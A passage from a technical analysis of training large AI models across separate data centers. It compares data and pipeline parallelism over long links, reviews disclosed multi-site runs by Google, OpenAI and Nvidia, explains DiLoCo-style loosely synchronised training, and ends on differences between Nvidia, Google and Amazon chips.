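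Some network adapters also have limits that matter only over long distances. Li and colleagues give the example of an Nvidia adapter that can track only 512 packets at a time per connection when it spreads them over several routes. At a delay of 1 millisecond, this limits each connection to 16 gigabits per second, however fast the fiber is. Opening more connections in parallel helps until the adapter runs out of room for them.

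### Which kind of parallelism should cross the long link

Tensor parallelism and expert parallelism have to stay within a campus, so a run can use only data parallelism and pipeline parallelism between campuses. Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips and sends each token to the experts selected for it.

Epoch AI uses data parallelism between sites. With two campuses, each sends one number per parameter at every step. In a pipeline, the first campus instead sends one list of activations per token and receives an equally long list of gradients. If N is the number of parameters, d the length of that list and B the number of tokens in a batch, the pipeline sends less data as long as

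B × d < N, or B < N/d.

Chen and colleagues list N/d for several models, including about 25 million tokens for Llama 3 405B, an ordinary model with 405 billion parameters, and 96 million for DeepSeek V3, a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek's batches were smaller than that, at about 60 million tokens, so a pipeline between two campuses would have sent less data. Pipelines generally suit mixture-of-experts models because extra experts add parameters without lengthening the activations. For Epoch AI's model and batch size, the two methods would send equal amounts if d were about 65,000, four times its value in Llama 3 405B.

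Timing matters as well as the amount of data. An all-reduce happens once per step, but a pipeline splits the batch into small portions, called microbatches, and each one has to cross the link twice. If a microbatch arrives late, the chips that need it sit idle, and the delay can carry over to later microbatches.

Chen and colleagues, at ETH Zürich, simulated training Llama 3 405B across two data centers with batches of about 17 million tokens. When the link carried 4 gigabytes per second, pipeline parallelism was up to 3.05 times as fast as data parallelism. The advantage shrank as bandwidth rose and became negligible above 1,024 gigabytes per second. At 64 gigabytes per second, or about half a terabit per second, pipeline parallelism took 1.3 times as long as training at a single site. Raising the network delay from 4 to 128 milliseconds made little difference, because each group of layers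 needed about 109 milliseconds for one forward pass, so much of the delay could overlap with computation.

These results are somewhat biased towards the pipeline, because the simulation assumed that none of the data-parallel traffic between sites overlapped with computing and gave the pipeline a schedule designed for slow links. An ordinary schedule alternates forward and backward passes in a fixed order, so the chips often wait for results from the other site. CrossPipe, the researchers' scheduling program, reorders the passes so that the chips have other work while they wait.

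Chen and colleagues tested this on a supercomputer with artificial delays. In one setting, an ordinary schedule took 0.32 seconds per microbatch and CrossPipe took 0.20. With twice the batch and twice the memory for activations, CrossPipe took about 0.15 seconds, the same as the ordinary schedule without delay. GeoPipe similarly starts more forward passes before the first gradients come back. On 64 Huawei chips in three data center regions, it cut the share of idle time by up to 79%, but this shortened steps by only about 9%.

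Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of parallelism on H100s. They connected separate clusters through spools of up to 500 km of fiber to simulate distance and switched off some of the links to reduce bandwidth. For an ordinary model with 17 billion parameters, they used another cluster of 64 GPUs and limited its bandwidth with software. At the slowest setting, the connection had a sixteenth of its full bandwidth.

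At that setting, data parallelism trained the 17-billion-parameter model 28% faster than a pipeline did. With half the batch size the two were equally fast, and with still smaller batches the pipeline was faster, which is consistent with the formula. For a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion parameters and 128 experts, the pipeline was 49% faster. In simulations of 100,000 GPUs, based on records of a real Meta run with an ordinary model, data parallelism performed as well as the pipeline or up to 6.6% better. Spreading the GPUs over more buildings slowed the pipeline more than it slowed data parallelism, because more neighbouring pipeline stages were in different buildings.

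The best arrangement therefore depends on the model, the batch and the link. The study's program, ScaleAcross Explorer, searches possible arrangements and estimates the time per step for each. On the real GPUs, its choices cut the time per step by 9% to 54% for the mixture-of-experts model and by up to 65% for the ordinary one, compared with settings Meta's engineers had tuned by hand. The largest reductions came on the slowest links. Its choices also cut the time per step by 16% to 38% compared with those of Sailor, an earlier program of the same kind that always puts the pipeline on the long link.

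In the simulation of 100,000 GPUs, the program saved only 1% to 8% because the engineers had already chosen data parallelism between buildings, the right choice for that run. Software like this can recover much of what a badly arranged run loses on a slow link, but a well-arranged run has less to gain.

Data parallelism also lets the other campuses continue if one drops out, because each holds the whole model. In a pipeline, the run would lose the layers held by that campus. These speed tests don't measure this advantage, which matters for a pool of many campuses.

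### Why firms would still prefer one large campus

Epoch AI concludes that its 23-site run is feasible, but it expects companies to choose a single large campus whenever they can get enough power for one. Long links add points of failure, and splitting a run makes it harder to schedule work, save progress and keep the sites synchronized. Each site also needs its own permits, skilled workers and materials. The fiber is cheap compared with the data centers, but getting permission to lay it across several states could be difficult.

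A single campus is also safer if training methods change. It can run any method that works across distant sites, as well as methods that need too much communication to work across them. Epoch AI notes that current trends, such as more reinforcement learning and synthetic data, suit separate sites, but a new technique could reverse this. Crusoe, a data center developer, has designed a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming that could grow to 10 gigawatts.

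The main reason to split a run across campuses is the difficulty of getting enough electricity at one site. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the American grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build for a single huge customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt. Once they need more than 10 gigawatts in total, it expects them to link sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Firms that pooled existing campuses would have to manage a more complex run, but they would already have the power connections that take years to get for a new site.

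## Which models have been trained across separate data centers?

Google has trained at least two generations of Gemini synchronously across several data centers, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster of chips. Nvidia has tested synchronous training over about 1,000 km. Companies disclose little about their largest runs, and their disclosures can be ambiguous. A "data center" can mean a single building, so a run across "multiple data centers" may have taken place on one campus.

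| Run | Owner of the machines | Chips | Distance | Link speed | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (2023) | Google | TPU v4, in pods of 4,096; total not given | not given | not given | not given |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | Microsoft | not given | not given | not given | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Google | TPU v5p, in pods of 8,960; total not given | not given | not given | not given |
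| Nemotron-4 340B test (2025) | Oracle | 3,072 Nvidia GPUs | about 1,000 km | not given | over 96% |

### Google's Gemini models

*Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) describes how Google trained Ultra, the largest version of the first Gemini, across several of its own data centers. Only gradients had to travel between pods, and the team found Google's network fast enough for ordinary synchronous training.

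Google's Pathways system made such a run easier to manage by letting a single program direct every chip. The compiler, which translates the model into instructions for the chips, also fixes the timing of each data exchange in advance. As a result, most of the traffic overlaps with computing, and each training step takes about the same time. Both methods suit a company that controls all the machines and fills its pods with identical chips.

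Google moved to the TPU v5p for *Gemini 2.5* (2025) and again used synchronous data parallelism between pods in several data centers. Google doesn't say how many chips it used, but two pods, the minimum that fits this description, would have 17,920. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, has said that the company trained Gemini at multiple sites with multiple clusters at each, which suggests that at least some of the traffic left the campus.

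The data centers Google used to train Gemini may have been fairly close together. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) wrote that Google could spread a synchronous run over several campuses within one region. One of Google's two main regions for this, around Council Bluffs, Iowa, had three sites about 24 km apart and a fourth about 80 km away in Nebraska. This is an outside account of what Google's system could do, and it doesn't establish where Google trained Gemini.

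The two Gemini reports also give efficiency figures, which are easy to misread. Ultra had a goodput of 97%, meaning that 97% of the elapsed time went into useful new steps. During the Gemini 2.5 run, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. About half of the remaining time went into rearranging the run after hardware failures, and the rest into rarer failures that the automatic system couldn't handle.

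Neither figure measures how much the distance between data centers slowed training. Failures account for nearly all the lost time in the Gemini 2.5 run, so any time spent waiting for gradients from other data centers must be part of the 93.4%. If a slow link had doubled the length of every step, those steps would still have counted as useful. Better evidence is that Google chose this arrangement for two generations of its leading model, so the extra chips were presumably worth more than any speed lost to the links.

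### Nvidia's test over 1,000 km

Nvidia's *Turbocharge LLM Training Across Long-Haul Data Center Networks* directly compares training in one data center with training across two. Nvidia first trained Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in an Oracle data center in Chicago. It then split the same number of GPUs equally between Chicago and another Oracle data center in Ashburn, Virginia. Training across both sites ran at more than 96% of the single-site speed, and model FLOP utilization fell from 51% to 49%.

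A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel to the other site and back. Light would need only about 10 milliseconds for a round trip through 1,000 km of fiber, so the cable probably takes a much longer route, and network equipment may add delay.

To reduce the effect of this delay, Nvidia's software sent only each site's total gradient over the long link. It split this exchange into chunks and sent them while the GPUs were still computing. Each site also kept its own copy of the optimizer's data, divided among its GPUs, to avoid sending it between sites.

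Nvidia doesn't give the GPU model, the batch size or the link's bandwidth, all of which affect how demanding the test was. A rough calculation suggests the test may have been fairly easy. At 2 bytes per entry, the gradient is 5.4 terabits. If the GPUs were H100s and each batch had 9 million tokens, a step would last about 12 seconds, including about 8 for the backward pass. A link of just 1 terabit per second could send the gradient in 5.4 seconds, mostly during the backward pass.

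A much larger run would leave less time to transfer data during computation. With 100 times as many GPUs and the same model and batch size, a step would last about 0.12 seconds. The round trip alone would take about a sixth of that time, and the 1-terabit link would be far too slow. Larger batches would help, but only up to the critical batch size.

The comparison covers speed and not the quality of the resulting model, but splitting a synchronous run between sites shouldn't affect quality.

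### OpenAI, GPT-4.5 and Microsoft's Fairwater sites

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on Glenn Lockwood's website, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company "had to go to multicluster training" because no single cluster could supply enough computing power. A cluster is a group of chips on a common network, and one campus can hold several, so this doesn't prove that the run spanned distant sites.

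OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* identifies the machines as Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers. Neither account specifies how many chips were used, how the clusters were linked, how OpenAI split the work or how much speed, if any, was lost. Tootoonchian said the run was at the limit of what OpenAI's earlier software could keep running. He most wanted better fault tolerance for another tenfold increase.

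According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*, OpenAI's next major model after GPT-4.5 took less computing power to train because OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. A newer model therefore didn't necessarily use more clusters, though Epoch AI expected later models to need more computing power again.

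Microsoft has since built data centers for OpenAI and other customers, and it intends to use these sites, called Fairwater, together. The first two are in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 1,100 km apart, and a dedicated optical network connects them. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in May 2025 that the company's AI network could carry up to 400 terabits per second and would allow training across several regions.

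If a single run had all 400 terabits per second, it could send the gradient of a 10-trillion-parameter model in 0.4 seconds, which would be acceptable for steps of ten seconds or more. But Guthrie's figure may describe the whole network, in which case the link between any two sites could be slower. Also, 400 terabits per second is a fifteenth of the capacity of each link in Epoch AI's proposed 10-gigawatt network.

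OpenAI's more recent disclosures concern the networks inside its data centers. *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) introduced Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a set of rules for moving data between GPUs that OpenAI developed with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. With MRC, the sender spreads the packets of one transfer over many paths, so a single crowded or broken path doesn't hold up the whole run.

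The Decoder's *OpenAI built a networking protocol with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia* reports that the MRC networking protocol runs on all of OpenAI's largest supercomputers with Nvidia GB200 chips. These include Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater machines. OpenAI therefore uses the same chips and protocol at sites with two different owners, which removes some of the obstacles to training one model across them.

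However, a common protocol doesn't connect the sites. StationLM's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network* (2026) transcribes a podcast in which OpenAI's engineers discuss thousands of switches and millions of optical links inside a single building. MRC addresses congestion and failures there. It might not work as well over 1,000 km, because a sender would learn of a lost packet much later.

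### A commercial link between two sites

Cloud companies have started to sell connections of this kind. WhiteFiber, which rents out GPUs, launched its Continuum system in October 2026. The system joins two data centers 83 km apart, which WhiteFiber offers to customers as one cluster. Both are in Georgia, according to DriveNets' *Scale-across AI*. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* that the system carries 136 terabits per second over 12 strands of fiber. WhiteFiber guarantees a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, including the 0.83 milliseconds light takes to travel through the fiber.

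In an earlier test, WhiteFiber (2026) measured 111.2 terabits per second using only part of the spectrum that the fiber can carry. The increase to 136 terabits per second shows how an owner can get more capacity from a cable already in the ground.

QTS provides Continuum's data centers, Zayo the fiber, DriveNets the network and WEKA the storage. But WhiteFiber operates the whole cluster, and the GPUs at both sites are Nvidia H200s, according to StorageReview's *WhiteFiber’s Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster*.

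WhiteFiber's bandwidth figures measure the link, not the speed of a training run. StorageReview mentions a comparison of single-site and two-site performance but gives no results. WhiteFiber's announcement of the earlier test does not name a trained model or give the number of GPUs.

Nvidia sells a competing system, Spectrum-XGS. In Nvidia's test between sites 10 km apart, the standard exchanges in its collective communication library ran up to 1.9 times as fast on Spectrum-XGS as on off-the-shelf Ethernet, the most common kind of data center network. This test also measured only communication, so a real training run would gain less whenever some of its communication happens during computing.

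Demand for such links is likely to grow. Shilov (2026) writes in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that these limits are pushing clusters of that size beyond single data centers. Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that connect regions.

### How the forecasts of 2024 turned out

In September 2024, Patel and colleagues argued that synchronous training at a single site was reaching its limits, and reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning to train across several campuses. GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 support the general prediction that training runs would outgrow one cluster or data center, though OpenAI's account doesn't show that its clusters were on different campuses.

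A more specific forecast was that Google would be able to conduct gigawatt-scale training runs across campuses in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 that year, but didn't say how much power the training used or how many campuses were involved, so the release doesn't show whether the forecast was correct.

Patel and colleagues considered it reasonable to assume bandwidth of 5 petabits per second between campuses in the same region and 1 petabit per second between regions. These assumptions were too cautious, as Meta has since reported 16 to 48 petabits per second between pairs of its data center regions.

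They also expected delay to become a bigger limit than bandwidth in the long term, though by their own figures that point is some way off. Sending the parameters of a 100-trillion-parameter model at 4 bytes each would take 3.2 seconds at 1 petabit per second and about 67 milliseconds at 48 petabits per second. Both times are longer than the roughly 43 milliseconds light needs for a round trip between the American coasts.

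The predicted shift to asynchronous training, in which groups of chips don't wait for one another at every step, has less support so far. Google trained Gemini 2.5 synchronously, and OpenAI's engineers were still designing networks for synchronous runs in 2026.

### How close these cases come to a merger

In each of the four training runs, one company owned all the machines. As far as the companies have disclosed, each run also used one family of chips and one software stack. A merger of rivals would have to combine machines from at least two owners in the same run.

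| Case | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5 | synchronous training of a leading model in several data centers | a second owner and a second make of chip |
| GPT-4.5 | training on several clusters that belong to another company | clusters with different owners |
| Nemotron-4 340B | synchronous training over about 1,000 km | the same distance with hundreds of thousands of GPUs; a second owner |
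| MRC at Abilene and Fairwater | one network protocol at sites with different owners | a run that uses both sites |
| WhiteFiber's Continuum | a fast link between two data centers, with parts from several suppliers | a second operator and a second make of chip |

Rival firms' campuses would also differ in size, whereas Nvidia divided its GPUs equally. Patel and colleagues suggest giving each campus a share of the batch proportional to its computing power. A campus with 75,000 GPUs would process about 75% as much text per step as one with 100,000 of the same GPUs, and the merged gradient would be a weighted average. The shares are easy to calculate as long as the chips are alike and their speeds stay steady.

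Control may be harder to divide between rival firms. Google uses a single program with an overview of every chip. Two competitors would have to either let a shared program direct both firms' machines or build software that coordinates two separate systems.

A natural next experiment would be for OpenAI to train one model across Abilene and a Fairwater site. Oracle and Microsoft would each supply some of the machines, but the chips, network protocol and developer would be the same at both sites. Any difficulties would come from the distance or from having two owners, rather than from mixing chips.

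## Can campuses synchronise less often without producing a worse model?

In loosely synchronised training, campuses train separate copies of the model and save bandwidth by merging them only occasionally. For models of up to about 10 billion parameters, merging a handful of copies produces a model nearly as good as one trained synchronously. The main uncertainty is whether this holds for the leading models, which are far larger.

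### How DiLoCo merges separate copies

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known method of this kind. The name stands for distributed low-communication training. Each round works as follows:

1. All learners start from the same parameters, θ_old.
2. Each learner trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW. These are the inner steps, and the learners exchange nothing during them.
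3. Each learner m subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, and the M learners average the differences. The result is the outer gradient, Δ.
4. An outer optimizer uses Δ to update θ_old, and every learner starts the next round from the updated parameters.

In symbols, the third stage is

Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m

Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M) / M

Only the merge uses the link between campuses. The outer gradient has one entry per parameter, so each merge moves as much data as one exchange of ordinary gradients.

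If the outer optimizer simply subtracted Δ from θ_old, the result would be the plain average of the copies. This worked poorly in the experiments. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum instead, which keeps a running total, v, of earlier outer gradients:

v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

Douillard and colleagues set η to 0.7 and μ to 0.9. Suppose a parameter starts at 10 and four campuses move it to 10.4, 10.2, 10.5 and 10.1. The average is 10.3, so Δ is −0.3. If v starts at zero, the update raises the parameter by 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.27), or about 0.4, to about 10.4. If the campuses again raise it by an average of 0.3 in the next round, the update raises it by about 0.57. Momentum enlarges changes that persist from round to round and dampens those that keep reversing.

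The main experiment used a small language model with 150 million parameters and eight learners that merged every 500 steps. The table gives the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next word, so lower is better.

| Training method | Computing used | Time taken | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Synchronous, with a batch eight times as large | 8 | 1 | 15.30 |
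| DiLoCo, eight learners | 8 | 1 | 15.02 |
| One learner, eight times as many steps | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo produced a better model than synchronous training with the same amount of computing and time. A single learner produced an even better one with the same computing, but it took eight times as long (last row).

The method tolerated long gaps between merges. Merging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%. When a random half of the outer gradients failed to arrive, perplexity rose by at most 2.1%. Adding learners brought diminishing returns. Going from 8 to 64 learners used eight times as much computing but lowered perplexity only from 15.08 to 14.95.

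### Sending the parameters in pieces

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic, but each merge still sends everything at once while the chips wait. Consider again two campuses training a model with 10 trillion parameters, whose gradient takes up 160 terabits. With steps of 5 seconds and a merge every 100 steps, they exchange 160 terabits every 500 seconds. This averages

160 terabits ÷ 500 seconds = 320 gigabits per second.

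But if waiting can add no more than 5% to the training time, each merge has to finish in 25 seconds. This requires a link of 6.4 terabits per second, which is unused most of the time.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changes the method in three ways. First, it divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and merges the learners' copies of different fragments at different times. With two fragments and a 100-step interval, for example, one is merged at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. Second, the learners keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the merged version arrives, each learner blends it with its own, slightly newer version. Third, the learners send each entry of the outer gradient as a 4-bit number.

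If the 10-trillion-parameter model had 100 equal fragments, the campuses could send one per step and use the link continuously.

| Method, two campuses | Average traffic | Bandwidth needed to limit waiting to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, no overlap with computing | 32 terabits per second | 640 terabits per second |
| DiLoCo, merging every 100 steps | 320 gigabits per second | 6.4 terabits per second |
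| With fragments that travel during training | 320 gigabits per second | about 320 gigabits per second |
| With 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers as well | 80 gigabits per second | about 80 gigabits per second |

The 2025 experiments applied all three changes to a one-billion-parameter model, trained by two learners on up to 250 billion tokens. The final error was 2.45, the same as with synchronous training, and the learners exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. On a 1-gigabit-per-second link, the run would take about 9 hours instead of 1,097.

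These changes affect one another, so they need testing together. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) let learners train during the exchange but did not divide the model into fragments. Its 1.5-billion-parameter models stopped learning properly after 500 to 900 steps, which suggests that merging only part of the model at a time helps keep training stable. Lu and colleagues analysed a related method mathematically and found that delay exponentially worsens the harm from compressing gradients. Streaming DiLoCo avoided serious trouble in its tests, but its main experiments used a delay of only one step.

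### What extra learners cost

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured how DiLoCo's results change with model size and the number of learners. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, searching for the best settings for each, and used the patterns they found to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the learners merged every 30 steps.

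| Parameters | One learner | Two learners | Four learners | Eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The figures show how the model's final error differs from that of ordinary synchronous training, so a minus sign means DiLoCo did better. With one learner there is nothing to merge, so the improvement comes entirely from the outer optimizer, which a synchronous run could also use. Separating the learners therefore increases error slightly more than the table indicates. At 2.4 billion parameters, the error was about 1.5% higher with eight learners than with one.

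Small differences in error can take a lot of computing to make up, because error falls slowly as computing increases. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to synchronous training, making up for a 0.3% higher error takes about 6% more computing, and making up for a 1.1% higher error takes about 25% more. Using the same study, Epoch AI estimates that going from one learner to eight is like losing a third of the computing.

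Synchronising less often may always leave a model slightly worse, or the gap may disappear in larger models. The results fit a small lasting gap at least as well. The gap shrank steadily up to 2.4 billion parameters, and the fitted curves imply that four learners should match synchronous training at about 4 billion parameters and eight learners at about 10 billion. But four learners were still 0.3% behind at 10 billion, no closer than at 2.4 billion. The settings for the larger models may have been slightly off, since nobody tuned them individually.

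Two of the study's findings also favour very large runs. The best batch size grew with the number of learners, doubling from one learner to eight according to the fitted formula, and larger batches would let a pool use more of its chips. Longer intervals between merges also raised the error less in larger models.

### Training without waiting for every campus

In DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, all learners must take part in each merge, so a slow campus holds up the others. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes this requirement. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a central program, the synchroniser, that runs on ordinary processors and keeps the shared version of the model.

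After every step, each learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed. When a fragment is due for merging, the synchroniser waits until a minimum number of learners have reported, which was one in most of Google's experiments. If time allows, it waits a little longer for more learners. It then collects their versions of the fragment, merges them, takes an outer step and sends the result to all learners, including any that missed the merge, which can contribute next time. The learners keep training throughout.

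The synchroniser gives each learner a weight:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

Both numbers are counted from the learner's last update of that fragment. Suppose one campus has processed 100 million tokens in 10 steps, or 10 million per step. In millions of tokens, its weight is 100 × 10 = 1,000. A campus that runs at half the speed with the same batch size has processed 50 million tokens in 5 steps, so its weight is 50 × 10 = 500. A third campus takes 10 steps with batches half as large. It has also processed 50 million tokens, but its weight is only 50 × 5 = 250. The formula gives more weight to the same number of tokens when they are processed in fewer, larger steps.

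Google also changed how the synchroniser averages the learners' outer gradients. Different learners' outer gradients were almost perpendicular, so simple averaging makes the outer step shrink as learners join. For example, the average of eight perpendicular arrows of equal length is only about 35% as long as each one. Google's synchroniser instead averages the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 learners, this raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average score from 52.7% to 54.5% on text tests and from 28.2% to 33.6% on image tests.

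Learners don't wait for one another, so they can also use different chips, and the rest can keep going when some fail. Google tested both the mixed chips and the failures.

### Google's results

Google's best-known bandwidth figures come from a simulation of eight data centers training a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, synchronous training needed 198 gigabits per second. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second with 4-bit compression and 3.3 with 16-bit numbers.

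Google also trained a model with 12 billion parameters, using eight learners in four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that training over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second ran more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. Google's researchers admit that this comparison is somewhat contrived, because a developer planning a large synchronous run would have reserved more bandwidth. A more useful result is that the scattered learners ran about as fast as learners in a single data center. Google reported only the speed of this run, not the quality of the model.

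The quality results come from other experiments, with models based on Google's Gemma 4. Douillard reports an average accuracy of 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for synchronous training. These scores appear to come from models with 5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The table covers several model sizes, always with eight learners and without simulated failures.

| Parameters and training data | Text, synchronous | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Images, synchronous | Images, Decoupled DiLoCo |
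|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, 26 billion tokens | 55.1% | 54.4% | 38.2% | 37.6% |
| 2 billion, 1.3 trillion tokens | 64.5% | 64.9% | 50.6% | 52.1% |
| 5 billion, 72 billion tokens | 62.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 47.2% |
| 5 billion, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1% | 69.8% | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| 9 billion, 141 billion tokens | 67.8% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 55.3% |

The text scores are practically equal. Decoupled DiLoCo's image scores are lower in three of the five rows, but not in the two with the most training data.

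Scores like these are too noisy to rule out a small loss of quality. Google gave the same further training to both of the 5-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. The Decoupled DiLoCo model then scored 35.4% on a test of school mathematics, against 23.8% for the synchronous model, but on a test of general knowledge it scored 18.6%, against 21.4% for the synchronous model. Chance differences of this size could easily hide a loss like the one Charles and colleagues measured. Google's researchers also mention a contrary result from 2025, when Acker and colleagues' version of DiLoCo produced a worse model than synchronous training.

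There is little left to gain from compression. Sending 4 bits per entry instead of 16 raised the error by only 0.09%, but sending 2 bits raised it by 32%.

### Extrapolating to the largest models

The bandwidth needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters and falls as steps get longer. In Google's simulation, the 5-billion-parameter model needs 0.17 gigabits per second with 5-second steps. A model with 10 trillion parameters is 2,000 times as large, so with steps of the same length it would need about 340 gigabits per second. The 2 to 5 gigabits per second of Google's real run would be far too little, but WhiteFiber's commercial link between two data centers in Georgia carries 400 times as much as the larger model would need.

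For the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan, the same calculation gives about 2.5 terabits per second. The synchronous version of that plan needs 6 petabits per second on each link, about 2,400 times as much.

The bandwidth required would grow with the model, because a developer of a leading model would add chips to keep training steps short. In the Streaming DiLoCo study's simulations, 1 to 5 gigabits per second was enough for models with 1 to 100 billion parameters. The larger models needed hardly any extra bandwidth because their steps took longer, which left more time for each exchange.

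Quality is much harder to extrapolate. Google's most compute-intensive comparison used 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²² operations. The largest runs at the end of 2026 probably take around 100,000 times as many. A loss of quality too small to notice in Google's tests could grow, stay the same or disappear over that range.

The number of learners also affects how much computing is needed. If each of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's plan were a separate learner, training would take about twice as much computing as with one learner, according to the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their DiLoCo runs. But the formula applies the same penalty to every size of model, and the study included no more than eight learners. A pool could avoid much of the extra computing by training synchronously within each region and treating the region as one learner.

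### Training over the public internet

Several small companies already use loosely synchronised training to combine computers over the public internet. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. Lu and colleagues report that the run used up to 112 H100s in five countries on three continents. Using DiLoCo, the learners trained for 100 inner steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then spent 7 minutes merging their updates as 8-bit numbers. Streaming DiLoCo could hide much of that wait.

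The quality loss seems to have been modest. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as a small Qwen model released around the same time and trained with a similar amount of computing.

Other projects have used larger models. Nous Research trained one with 40 billion parameters, and in December 2025 Covenant AI was training one with 72 billion. A 2026 paper by Lidin and colleagues describes the pretraining of Covenant AI's model. In China, the DeepLink project connected data centers in two cities more than 1,500 km apart to train a model with over 100 billion parameters. Training a large model this way shows that the method runs at that size, but judging the loss in quality would also require a synchronous run with the same model and data.

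In its December 2025 review, Epoch AI found that the largest pretraining runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4. The computing used in the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the leading models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that it will, mainly because of the number of chips required. The largest active network it found trained at about a three-hundredth of the speed of a leading data center. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, comparable to those of the leading models of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI expects better compression and scheduling to keep bandwidth from being the main obstacle.

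A pool of a few large campuses would face different problems from a training run on home computers over the internet. The pool would already have the chips, and each campus could hold the whole model. Home computers usually can't, so Pluralis Research divides the layers of its models among them and compresses the activations up to 100-fold. Home connections also upload only about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, training a model like DeepSeek V3 synchronously would take about 5,000 years. An internet run may also involve thousands of learners. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a run with 10,000 learners would need six times as much computing as a centralised run.

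### Whether large campuses should do it

For owners who can lay enough fiber, saving bandwidth may not justify even a small loss in quality. The network in Epoch AI's synchronous plan, including amplifiers and transceivers, might add just under 2% to the construction cost, and waiting for exchanges might add at most 5% to the training time. Four learners needed about 6% more computing in the 10-billion-parameter test, so the two approaches would cost about the same. With eight learners and the 25% penalty measured at 2.4 billion parameters, synchronous training would be clearly cheaper.

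Loosely synchronised training makes more sense for existing campuses with only a few hundred gigabits or a few terabits per second between them. They could start a joint run without waiting years for permits and new cable. Decoupled DiLoCo also suits campuses that run at different speeds or often drop out.

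## What makes Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips hard to combine?

Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips all spend most of their time multiplying matrices, but they use different circuits, software and networks. Most of these differences only add engineering work or slow training somewhat, but two are more serious. The fast links inside one maker's racks don't connect to another's, which rules out tensor and expert parallelism between different makers' chips. The makers' collective libraries, the software chips use to exchange and add up data, are also incompatible, so a joint run can't start until someone makes them work together.

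Moving a model to another make of chip, known as porting, lets each campus train the model on its own. To train one model together, the campuses must also merge their gradients. Most of the published evidence is about porting.

### The latest chips

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives Google's own figures for the TPU 8t, its newest chip for large training runs. The figures for Nvidia's Rubin come from Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, and most of those for Amazon's Trainium3 come from Introl's *Amazon's Trainium3 throws down the gauntlet in the AI chip wars*.

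| | Nvidia Rubin | Google TPU 8t | Amazon Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, quadrillion operations per second | 35 (4-bit) | 12.6 (4-bit) | 2.5 (8-bit) |
| Memory | 288 GB | 216 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 22 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s |
| Chips on one fast network | 72 | 9,600 | 144 |
| Shape of the fast network | switched | three-dimensional torus | switched |
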